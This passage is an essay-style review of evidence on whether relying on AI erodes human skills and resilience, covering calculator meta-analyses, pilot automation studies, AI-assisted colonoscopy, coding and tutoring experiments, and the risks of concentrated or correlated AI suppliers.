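Keeping up a skill also takes time that could go to learning something else. A child who practises long division has less time for geometry or statistics, and if a machine divides perfectly well, the practice may be wasted. In April 1980 America's National Council of Teachers of Mathematics urged schools to take full advantage of calculators. *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) records the council's reasoning that some computational skills would "no longer retain their same importance". But the Los Angeles Times reported in *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators* (1987) that some parents and teachers feared children would become so dependent on calculators that they would never really learn to add, subtract, multiply and divide.

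Researchers tested that fear more thoroughly than most fears about technology. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) brought together two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) covered 54. Both compared pupils who had used calculators in lessons with pupils who had not.

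The results below are effect sizes, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. An effect of +0.20 would move an average pupil from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it. The two meta-analyses measured outcomes in slightly different ways.

| Effect of using calculators in lessons | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
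| Calculation, tested without calculators | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with calculators | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem-solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The top row matters most here because it is a small withdrawal test. When the researchers took the calculators away, the pupils did about as well as those who had never had them, or slightly better. The exception was Grade 4 (ages nine to ten in the US), where Hembree and Dessart found an effect of −0.15 on calculation without a calculator. An analysis of international tests from 2007 found a similar pattern. Ten-year-olds scored lower in countries that allowed unrestricted calculator use than in countries that restricted or banned it, while 14-year-olds scored higher in countries with unrestricted use than in countries with a ban. Countries differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot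 show that calculators caused the differences.

On the whole, though, the pessimists were wrong about calculators. What this implies about AI is less clear. Most of the studies in the 2003 meta-analysis tested pupils immediately after the lessons, and too few retested them later to show whether the skills lasted. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000), the dissertation that preceded the meta-analysis, had the same gap. Its results also came from classes that added calculators to traditional teaching. The pupils were still learning arithmetic, so these studies could not show what happens when a school stops teaching it because a machine can do it.

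In studies of how schools taught with calculators, the teaching seemed to matter a great deal. One English project gave children calculators throughout primary school but also taught them mental methods, such as breaking numbers into easier parts, and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. A follow-up study that Hodgen and colleagues describe found that these children calculated more fluently than a comparison group and used calculators less. In the United States, Cavanagh (2008), in *The Calculator Question*, reported a Vanderbilt University study in which the benefit of a calculator depended on whether children already knew their multiplication facts. The lesson for AI may be that a tool does little damage to a skill that people keep teaching and practising. That would reassure only hospitals that still train their radiologists to read scans without AI.

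### Is AI a bigger calculator?

Critics of comparing AI to a calculator point out that a calculator does one narrow thing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, suggest that losing speed at mental arithmetic may not matter much because calculators are highly reliable, the skill has clear limits, and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, affect reasoning, writing and judgement together. They are also less reliable than calculators, so someone who loses those abilities cannot depend on the tool as safely. A person whose critical thinking has weakened may also do worse at tasks that never involved AI.

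*The extended hollowed mind*, published in December 2025, accepts the comparison between AI and calculators when people hand over fixed procedures or looking things up, but rejects it when they hand over "integrative reasoning", such as weighing evidence and building an argument. Sternberg (2024) makes a similar distinction in *Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence*, allowing that people might reasonably give up spelling or arithmetic but not creative skill.

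These arguments are about what could happen, and none includes a measurement of the difference. The argument about reliability also gets weaker as models improve. If AI eventually makes fewer mistakes than the people it helps, only the objections about breadth and availability will remain.

Breadth may matter less than these writers suppose. Fixed-asset accounting is a narrow procedure with clear rules, so by the test in *The extended hollowed mind* it was sensible to hand over, yet the accounting firm still got into serious trouble. For essential functions, it is more useful to ask whether anyone else can do the work in time than whether the work is intellectually deep.

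Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, take a position between the two sides. They agree that earlier aids mostly led people to reorganise their thinking and specialise, with no general decline. They argue that AI is different because it explains, weighs evidence and recommends, and so takes over some of the judging people used to do themselves. But they blame the way people delegate more than delegation itself. If users have to justify their conclusions and compare sources, they may keep their judgement while using AI heavily. This resembles what the English schools did with calculators, but it may not work as well for AI.

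### A teacher, and a radiologist where there was none

Defenders can also reply that AI, unlike writing or calculators, can teach the skills it displaces. Socrates complained that a text cannot answer questions, but a chatbot can, and it can also set exercises and explain the same point in another way. A radiologist whose skills had declined could practise on old scans with an AI tutor before any emergency. If access to AI were withdrawn, the tutor might be gone too, but an open-weight model too weak to run a radiology department might still be good enough to teach in one. It is unclear whether people could relearn fast enough.

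AI can also supply expertise to people who never had it. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, a plan for an experiment on students, lists earlier studies in which AI made people more productive at professional writing, customer support and consulting. Those people could already do their jobs to some degree, so the studies do not show that AI can give expertise to people who have none. But if it can, that changes how one should think about dependence.

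Imagine a remote clinic that has never had a radiologist and cannot read urgent scans. With AI, it reads 20 a day. By the criterion used here, this service depends entirely on AI, because without it the clinic would again read none. Yet losing the AI would leave the clinic where it started, after years in which patients had received diagnoses they would otherwise have missed. It would be perverse to refuse the AI to avoid depending on it.

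The case is different if the clinic used to send its scans to a city hospital, which then closed that service because nobody needed it. Losing the AI would now leave patients worse off than they were before the clinic adopted it. The clinic's own staff would have lost no skill in either case.

### Evidence that would set AI apart

This view already allows that people who rely on a tool often get worse at working without it, so a finding that doctors read scans less well after years of using AI would not be enough to refute it. Measuring fallback capacity across a whole country would be a better test. If that capacity fell below what an emergency required, Read's pencil would no longer be a good comparison.

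Building on the calculator studies, researchers could follow two groups of trainees for several years, one with AI and one without. Both groups would get the same unaided practice and then be examined without AI. If the AI group did much worse, the reassuring results for calculators would not carry over to AI. If it did just as well, the danger would lie mainly in schools and employers that stop providing the practice.

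For electricity, the important evidence is whether people can repair the system without AI. An operator could test this in a controlled exercise by switching off its AI tools and asking staff to restore a failed data centre or part of a power grid. Failure at one site might only mean that the site was badly run. If most operators failed, and the specialists they would call for help needed the same AI, people would have built systems that they could not restart without AI.

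## The view that the danger lies in too few suppliers

A third view is that people could depend on AI as comfortably as they depend on electricity if AI also came from many suppliers. A power grid draws on many generating stations, so a city seldom notices when one fails. On this view, it would be acceptable for a hospital to be unable to read its scans without AI, provided that no single company, country, cloud operator or chip maker could take the AI away.

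On this view, an organisation should be able to switch between several interchangeable models, keep an open-weight model on its own computers, and sign contracts that let it leave a supplier with its data and enough notice. These measures don't add to fallback capacity, but they don't need to if the danger lies in having too few suppliers.

### What regulators have found

Financial regulators come closest to holding this view, though they can worry about suppliers without thinking that lost skills are harmless. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) divides the supply of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, trained models, and the applications people use. Specialised chips are the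 most concentrated layer, and a few global companies dominate cloud computing. Some companies sell at several layers and may price their products to encourage customers who buy a model to buy cloud services too. Buying both from one company is convenient, but it can make switching suppliers harder.

The best figures the FSB found come from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers had implemented 33% of the firms' uses of AI in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. When firms named their main suppliers of models, the top three accounted for 44% of the answers, up from 18%. For cloud services, the top three accounted for about three-quarters. But firms rated only about 16% of the supplier-implemented uses as highly important to their business. The surveys are therefore good evidence that supply was becoming more concentrated, but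 weak evidence that essential functions already depended on these suppliers. The latest of these figures are also two years old and may be out of date, given how quickly AI changes.

Regulators have since become more insistent. The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns of "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers". EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) summarises research the central bank published in the same month, which found that institutions using the same technology can share its risks even when they use it for different tasks. One bank might use a model to detect fraud and another to score loans, and a fault in the model could hurt both.

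In June 2026 the FSB (2026) proposed 12 voluntary "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI, two of which deal with cyber, technology and supplier risks. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, urged firms and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Bailey was writing about cyberattacks, but he described a common-cause failure, and such failures greatly reduce the value of a spare supplier.

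### Thirty-two seconds or nine hours

Suppose, for illustration, that each of three suppliers is unavailable 1% of the time. A customer who uses only one of them would lose service for about 88 hours a year. If the three fail independently, all of them would be down at once about one millionth of the time (1% × 1% × 1%), so a customer who could switch instantly among them would lose service for about 32 seconds a year.

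If a shared cause also disables all three suppliers 0.1% of the time, it alone produces almost nine hours of outage a year, about a thousand times as long as the outage would be without that cause.

If each of *n* suppliers is down for a fraction *p* of the time, and a shared cause disables them all for a fraction *c*, the customer has no service for a fraction *c* + (1 − *c*)*pⁿ* of the time. Adding suppliers shrinks *pⁿ* quickly but does not change *c*.

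| Number of suppliers | Yearly time without service, independent failures only | Yearly time without service, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 hours 36 minutes | 96 hours 16 minutes |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 9 hours 38 minutes |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| 4 | 0.3 seconds | 8 hours 46 minutes |

With the shared cause included, a second supplier saves the customer more than 86 hours of downtime a year, a third saves 52 minutes and a fourth saves less than a minute. Halving the shared cause would save over four hours. A customer with two suppliers should therefore usually ask what the two have in common before paying for a third.

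A yearly average also does not show how long each failure lasts. Nine hours a year could mean one nine-hour outage every year, or a month-long outage about once in 82 years. During that month, the hospital with four radiologists would leave 240 urgent scans unread each day, or 7,200 in all. By the criterion used here, the length of the longest outage matters more than the average.

The calculation also assumes that the remaining suppliers can take on the extra work. If three suppliers of equal size share a market and one fails, the other two must each handle 50% more. Without enough spare computers, they may slow down or fail as well. A customer who has reserved capacity with a second supplier is much safer than one who plans to buy it after the first supplier fails.

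### What rival suppliers have in common

Two competing AI companies may rent computers from the same cloud operator, so a customer who pays both may still be exposed to that operator's failures. Data centres in one region may draw on the same power grid. Rival systems may also rely on the same free software libraries, and the FSB notes that financial firms have little recourse if one of those libraries has a serious bug.

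A chip shortage would cause trouble more slowly. If a war or an export ban cut off new chips, computers already running would keep working, but suppliers could not easily expand or replace broken machines. Every company that bought from the same chip maker would have this problem at once.

A government can cut off several suppliers at once, even if they share no equipment. Three American companies all have to obey American law, so an order from Washington could cut a European hospital off from all three on the same day. A government can also stop its own institutions from using a model that still works elsewhere, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

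An open-weight model on the hospital's own computers deals with several of these causes. It needs no cloud operator, it can run on the hospital's generator, and a foreign government cannot switch it off remotely. The FSB adds that small language models need much less computing power than large ones, which makes local use more practical. The hospital still needs suitable chips, and staff who can install the model, keep it secure and test it on real scans, because without that test the hospital does not know whether the model would work as a backup.

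Contracts help mainly with commercial disputes. A right to leave after six months is of little use to a department whose urgent scans can wait only hours, and a supplier must obey its own country's law whatever the contract says. The FSB suggests that regulators estimate how long switching suppliers would take and what it would cost. In 2025 it found little sign that any regulators were examining in depth whether firms could replace their AI services. It also warned that using too many suppliers can make a firm's systems hard to manage.

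### A cheap spare from China

Some American companies have already adopted much of this remedy, which alarms two committees of the US House of Representatives. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, despite a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

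Airbnb's arrangement looks much like what a regulator worried about too few suppliers might recommend. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese firm Alibaba, on computers in the United States. One assistant built on these models handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so it had no subscription that could be cancelled.

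The chairs reply that cheap models can create a new dependence. Some recent licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Companies also adapt models, rename them and build them into other products, which makes them hard to trace. Replacing them can take months.

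The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. If Beijing stopped releasing new models tomorrow, Airbnb would still have the ones it had downloaded. Those would gradually fall behind newer models, but the company could use that time to find a replacement. The chairs' argument that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss is stronger, since a company can have a copy of a model without knowing everything it will do. Guest support is also not an essential function, so the three companies show how quickly a model can spread but provide little evidence about hospitals or power grids.

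For an American user, the American government may be the more likely source of a sudden withdrawal. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the joint report's 12 recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Under such a ban, a utility that had kept Qwen as its reserve might have to replace it even though it still worked.

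The chairs also want an American open-weight initiative, so they are advocating national AI capacity as well as criticising Chinese models. The House had already taken up the idea. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Good domestic models would protect a country against a foreign government's decision. But if a country used only its own models, all its suppliers would be subject to the same laws and might depend on the same power grid. A mixture of domestic and foreign models would be a better reserve if the foreign ones were safe enough to use. American open models would also share one of the dangers the chairs describe, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards.

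### When every model makes the same mistake

The main objection to this view is that spare suppliers do not restore human judgement. A second model can replace one that has stopped working, but it is unlikely to catch an error that both models learned.

If the hospital whose radiology AI misreads 2% of its 400 urgent scans a day bought a second model with the same error rate, it could have a doctor look at every scan on which the two disagree. If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.04% of scans, or about one a week. But if the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, both would be wrong on 1% of scans, or 28 a week, and no doctor would look at those scans because the models would agree.

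Models may well share mistakes, because developers train them on similar data and sometimes on the output of other models. The House committees report that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect the output of leading American models and copy their abilities. If that is right, a Chinese model kept as a backup for an American one could have inherited some of its faults.

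A related worry is that one AI system serving everybody might inform people less well than several specialised ones. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a mathematical model. Each person starts with some information and repeatedly revises their belief towards a weighted average of what the people around them believe. An AI "aggregator" trains on these beliefs and gives people a combined answer, which they partly adopt, so its answers influence its own later training. The researchers measure the "learning gap", the distance between the belief everyone eventually reaches and the one they would have reached by pooling all the original information perfectly.

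The version that matters here has two communities and two topics. For example, doctors might know about a new disease and farmers about a crop blight. The right answer on each topic is 1, and people who know nothing about it start at 0. A global aggregator has to use one set of training weights for both topics. If it gives doctors 70% of the weight and farmers 30%, its initial answers are 0.7 on the disease and 0.3 on the blight. Shifting weight to the farmers improves the answer on the blight and worsens the one on the disease. Two local aggregators, one trained on doctors' beliefs about the disease and the other on farmers' beliefs about the blight, both start at 1.

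People's later conversations change these numbers but do not remove the conflict. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that replacing the local aggregators with a single global one worsens learning on at least one topic. They also prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics compared with having none, so they are not arguing against AI in general. If a global aggregator retrains too quickly on beliefs it helped form, almost no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across the range of societies they consider.

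These theorems describe a simplified society and use no data from a real one. They assume that the community which knows a topic relies most on the aggregator for that topic. Competition between several global models is left to future research, so the theorems do not show that three general-purpose chatbots are better than one. If all three are trained on much the same text, they may resemble a single global aggregator, despite having different owners. The result supports specialised models more than it supports additional suppliers, and the two aims can conflict because a specialised field may have room for only one good supplier.

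Defenders of the supplier view can reply that models share errors to varying degrees, and that a hospital can measure the overlap by running both models on old scans whose correct readings it knows. It can then choose a backup whose mistakes differ from those of its main model, even if the backup is slightly less accurate. People who learned from the same textbooks also make the same mistakes, so replacing one of the models with a doctor would not guarantee independent errors.

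They can also point out that finding errors takes far fewer people than doing all the work. One radiologist who reads 40 urgent scans a day without AI could check a tenth of the hospital's total. If both models misread 1% of scans, that radiologist would see one of these errors every two or three days on average, and the hospital would probably learn of the problem within a couple of weeks. But it would still have no reliable model to switch to, and too few radiologists to take over while someone fixed one of the models. The check also works only if the radiologist can still recognise a wrong reading after years of working alongside the models.

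## Do professionals lose their skills when AI does the work?

That radiologist's ability to recognise a wrong reading depends largely on continued practice, because people keep most of their skills by using them. Automation reduces practice, and usually takes over the easy cases first.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers automate the routine work because they know how to specify it. The operator still has to do whatever the engineers could not automate, and has to take over when the machine fails. These are the hardest cases, and the operator is now out of practice because the machine does the routine work that used to keep their skills up. Watching the machine is a poor substitute for that practice, since few people can concentrate for hours on something that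 almost never goes wrong. A more reliable machine therefore needs a better-trained operator, because the operator so rarely gets to do the job.

Bainbridge also noticed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually learned its workings by running it by hand, but their successors could not be expected to have that skill. So automation might seem to work well for a generation while the plant relied on skills it no longer taught.

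This mechanism is plausible, but we cannot infer from it how much skill people lose or how quickly. AI might even improve their skills for a while. A radiologist whose AI handles the clear scans and passes on the doubtful ones will see more difficult scans in a week than before, and may learn the most from those.

### Pilots who can fly but lose their place

Commercial aviation has the longest record of skilled people working beside machines that do much of their job. These machines are autopilots and navigation computers rather than modern AI, but the pilots are in the position Bainbridge described. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, tracking their position and calculating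 in their heads.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in pilots who had never stopped flying. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, into a NASA simulator and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two of them ever practised after turning off both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to move the controls.

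Navigation was much worse. All 16 pilots had once learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised it. When they flew without the computer that normally follows the route, only one got through the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing with no significant error. Four did not set the final course to the runway. Seven misjudged where to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then failed to fly the published heading.

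The researchers also broke some instruments and secretly switched off the system that would have warned the pilots. Nearly all the pilots noticed something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When the altimeter failed, five pilots never compared it with the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times.

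The main weakness of this study is that Casner and colleagues had not tested the same pilots earlier and had no comparison group that still navigated by hand, so some of the pilots may always have been poor navigators. The pilots also had less help than usual, because the copilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and had been told not to point out mistakes. But the same 16 people flew well by hand and navigated poorly, which matches what the 1971 study found.

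Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. Perhaps pilots lose their skills when they stop following what the computer is doing, but it is also possible that weaker pilots daydream more.

If the pattern holds outside the cockpit, professionals could lose the skills AI takes over sooner than they lose manual skills. Reading a scan or finding a fault in a program depends much more on remembering what comes next and noticing when two things disagree than on steady hands. A surgeon might still be able to stitch after years without much practice, but lose the ability to diagnose much sooner.

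### Fewer growths found in Poland

The best-known evidence about AI itself comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Because of a separate trial, the AI was on some days and off others, so the researchers could see how doctors who had got used to it worked without it.

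They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors performed without AI in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% when working without it afterwards. That is 60 fewer patients per thousand, although with samples of this size the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 105.

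No group of doctors in the study went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed time to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors might have missed more because they were busier or more tired. But the clinics were no longer doing the screening examinations, so their workload may have grown less than this suggests. The patients were probably different too. They were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted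 for age and sex and still found a fall. They could not adjust for every reason a person might be on a waiting list, and for over a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

One of their less noticed figures makes the result harder to interpret. After AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used it and 22.4% when they didn't, but before then they had found them in 28.4%. In 20 randomised trials elsewhere, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points, so if the doctors had lost only some of their unaided skill, one would expect AI to have made up for most of the loss. The doctors may have become so passive that even their work with AI got worse, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour deskilling, and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it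 with doctors whose skills had already declined from using AI.

Two other details complicate the conclusion that the doctors lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed the same at about 0.06 per examination, so the doctors may mainly have missed less dangerous growths. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, also had the steepest fall. This may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good three months to be followed by a more ordinary three months even if nothing else changes.

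Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses and call for randomised trials. Their result is weak evidence that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a good reason to run those trials.

### Lost skill or less effort?

Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They might instead have got into the habit of looking less carefully because they were used to AI help. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that using AI may leave doctors less motivated and less focused when it is off.

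A doctor who has only become less careful might be back to normal within days of learning that the AI was gone, while one who has lost the skill would need retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by switching the AI off for several months and measuring how quickly detection recovered.

People can do worse without having forgotten anything. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Half had a chatbot that already had the answers, but it was taken away without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the chatbot solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so they had most likely stopped trying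 as hard.

Part of that first gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment with 585 people, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before introducing the chatbot and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically clear.

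Most of the remaining harm was among the 61% of chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated to begin with. They also earned the same fee however well they did, whereas a doctor treating a patient has better reasons to keep trying.

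Trusting AI too much can also cause bad results while it is still running. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment on 758 consultants in which AI improved their work on most tasks. On one problem, which the researchers chose because the AI would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. They may have been as capable as ever, but they trusted the AI's wrong answer.

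The most famous study in this field, by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at MIT, recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. According to Turner (2026), in *AI doesn't need to replace humans to weaken human capability*, those who wrote with a chatbot showed less brain engagement and did worse when they no longer had the chatbot. Stankovic and colleagues (2026) have criticised the study's small sample and its analysis of the brain recordings. Even if the recordings are right, less brain activity during a task doesn't show that people have lost the ability to do it.

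### Learning with the answer within reach

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience, to learn Trio, a set of ready-made tools for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

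The programmers who used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports 17%. This gap would place the average AI user below roughly 77% of those who worked without it. The AI users also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. They ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI users.

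Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
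| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny and people sorted themselves into them, so the table can't show that asking better questions would have helped the people who scored 24%. It does show that people can use AI and still learn something, since the two people with the highest average had let the AI write their code.

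Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so hostility to AI is unlikely to explain the result. The study does have limits. The session took about an hour, the quiz followed immediately, and nobody needed Trio for their job. The AI was a chatbot that answered questions, whereas programmers in 2026 often use agents that edit the code directly. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to leave people with even less understanding.

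The researchers also had trouble getting participants to work without AI. In their first trial run, 35% of the group told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter warnings. The researchers had to change recruitment platforms and check the screen recordings.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a larger experiment that found much the same thing among nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, some had an unrestricted chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints but not the answer.

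The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guided tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam, pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot did 17% worse than those who had never had AI, while those with the guided tutor did about as well. Percentages make both effects look larger than they were, because the scores were low to begin with. The estimates in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, work out as follows:

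| Average marks out of 100 | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

So the harm was about five marks. The guided tutor's very large advantage during practice disappeared in the exam, which means the tutor protected the pupils from harm but taught them nothing extra that the exam could detect.

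When the researchers asked the unrestricted chatbot for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues compared problems it usually got right with problems it usually got wrong, and concluded that its mistakes were not the main cause of the harm to pupils' learning. Pupils' most common message was a request for the answer. A 2026 chatbot would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so pupils would have one less reason to do the work themselves.

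The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment does not show whether the harm lasted. Liu and colleagues mention a study by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates had lasting losses after doing coursework with AI, but most experiments of this kind test people on the same day.

### Results that point the other way

Some studies have found little or no harm. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review, lists a 2023 randomised trial in which an AI code generator helped children aged 10 to 17 complete more programming tasks without harming their later work by hand. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) reports that another review, of 58 studies on AI agents in programming courses, found superficial learning through over-reliance in about two-thirds of them, but not in the rest. Tsipursky also points to customer-support workers who kept some of their gains during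 AI outages, perhaps because they had seen how each customer reacted to what they wrote.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, July 2026) compared two kinds of AI help for 54 computing students building a small game as a web page. One group used an agent that edited their code, and the other used a chatbot that offered only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent finished faster and with better results, but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked.

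Next, all the students had to add features to their game with only the limited chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did no worse than the others, even though they understood their code less. They had better code to start from, which seems to have roughly offset their weaker understanding.

Balepur and colleagues still see a hidden drawback to using the agent. After they adjusted statistically for the quality of each student's first version, students who had used the agent did worse at extending it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because the agent itself affected how good the first version was. A student who reached a given standard alone was probably a better programmer than one who reached it with the agent.

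The finding is relevant to organisations that lose their AI, because they keep the work it has already done. If that work is good, staff may manage for some time without understanding it well. But repairing a hospital's records system might be harder than adding a reset button to a small game.

### What people notice about themselves

Many professionals think they are losing skills to AI, or soon will. In a June 2026 survey of US health workers, 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians said they worried about losing skills, Lenharo reported in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). These figures don't show how many have lost skills, because people can worry about a loss that never happens or lose a skill without noticing.

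People don't judge their own learning very reliably. The Turkish pupils who did worse in the exam did not think they had learned less, and those with the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done. Programmers seem to be somewhat better judges. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, those who had worked without AI correctly reported learning more. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study knew that the agent left them with a weaker understanding, but preferred it because it was quick.

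Surveys are more useful when they ask people what they do. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey published in November, software engineers reported that with AI they less often break a large problem into parts before writing code or step through a program line by line to find a fault. This does not show that they have become worse at either. But Shen and Tamkin saw the widest gap in finding faults, so engineers are practising less in the skill that seems most sensitive to practice.

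Junior programmers describe something similar. *Verification-Conditioned Use*, a set of interviews from July 2026, quotes one who expects never to be as good as "someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". In 12 of 13 accounts in the study, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, because the AI answers such questions. They still ask about the project's conventions and the business. The seniors presumably get more done, but they lose a way of finding out what the juniors don't know.

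### Forgetting and never learning

The evidence that AI causes never-skilling is stronger than the evidence that it causes deskilling. Shen and Tamkin's programmers did not know Trio beforehand, and the Turkish pupils were still learning the mathematics, so neither group had much to forget. In both experiments, the researchers randomly assigned access to AI, which rules out most other explanations, and the people who could just ask it for the solution learned less.

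The evidence that AI causes deskilling rests heavily on an uncontrolled comparison involving 19 Polish doctors. People almost certainly lose skills they stop using, as the 1971 pilots did after four months. But nobody has convincingly shown that professionals who use AI at work practise so little that they lose their skills. They may still do plenty of the work themselves, as the Polish doctors did on days when the AI was off.

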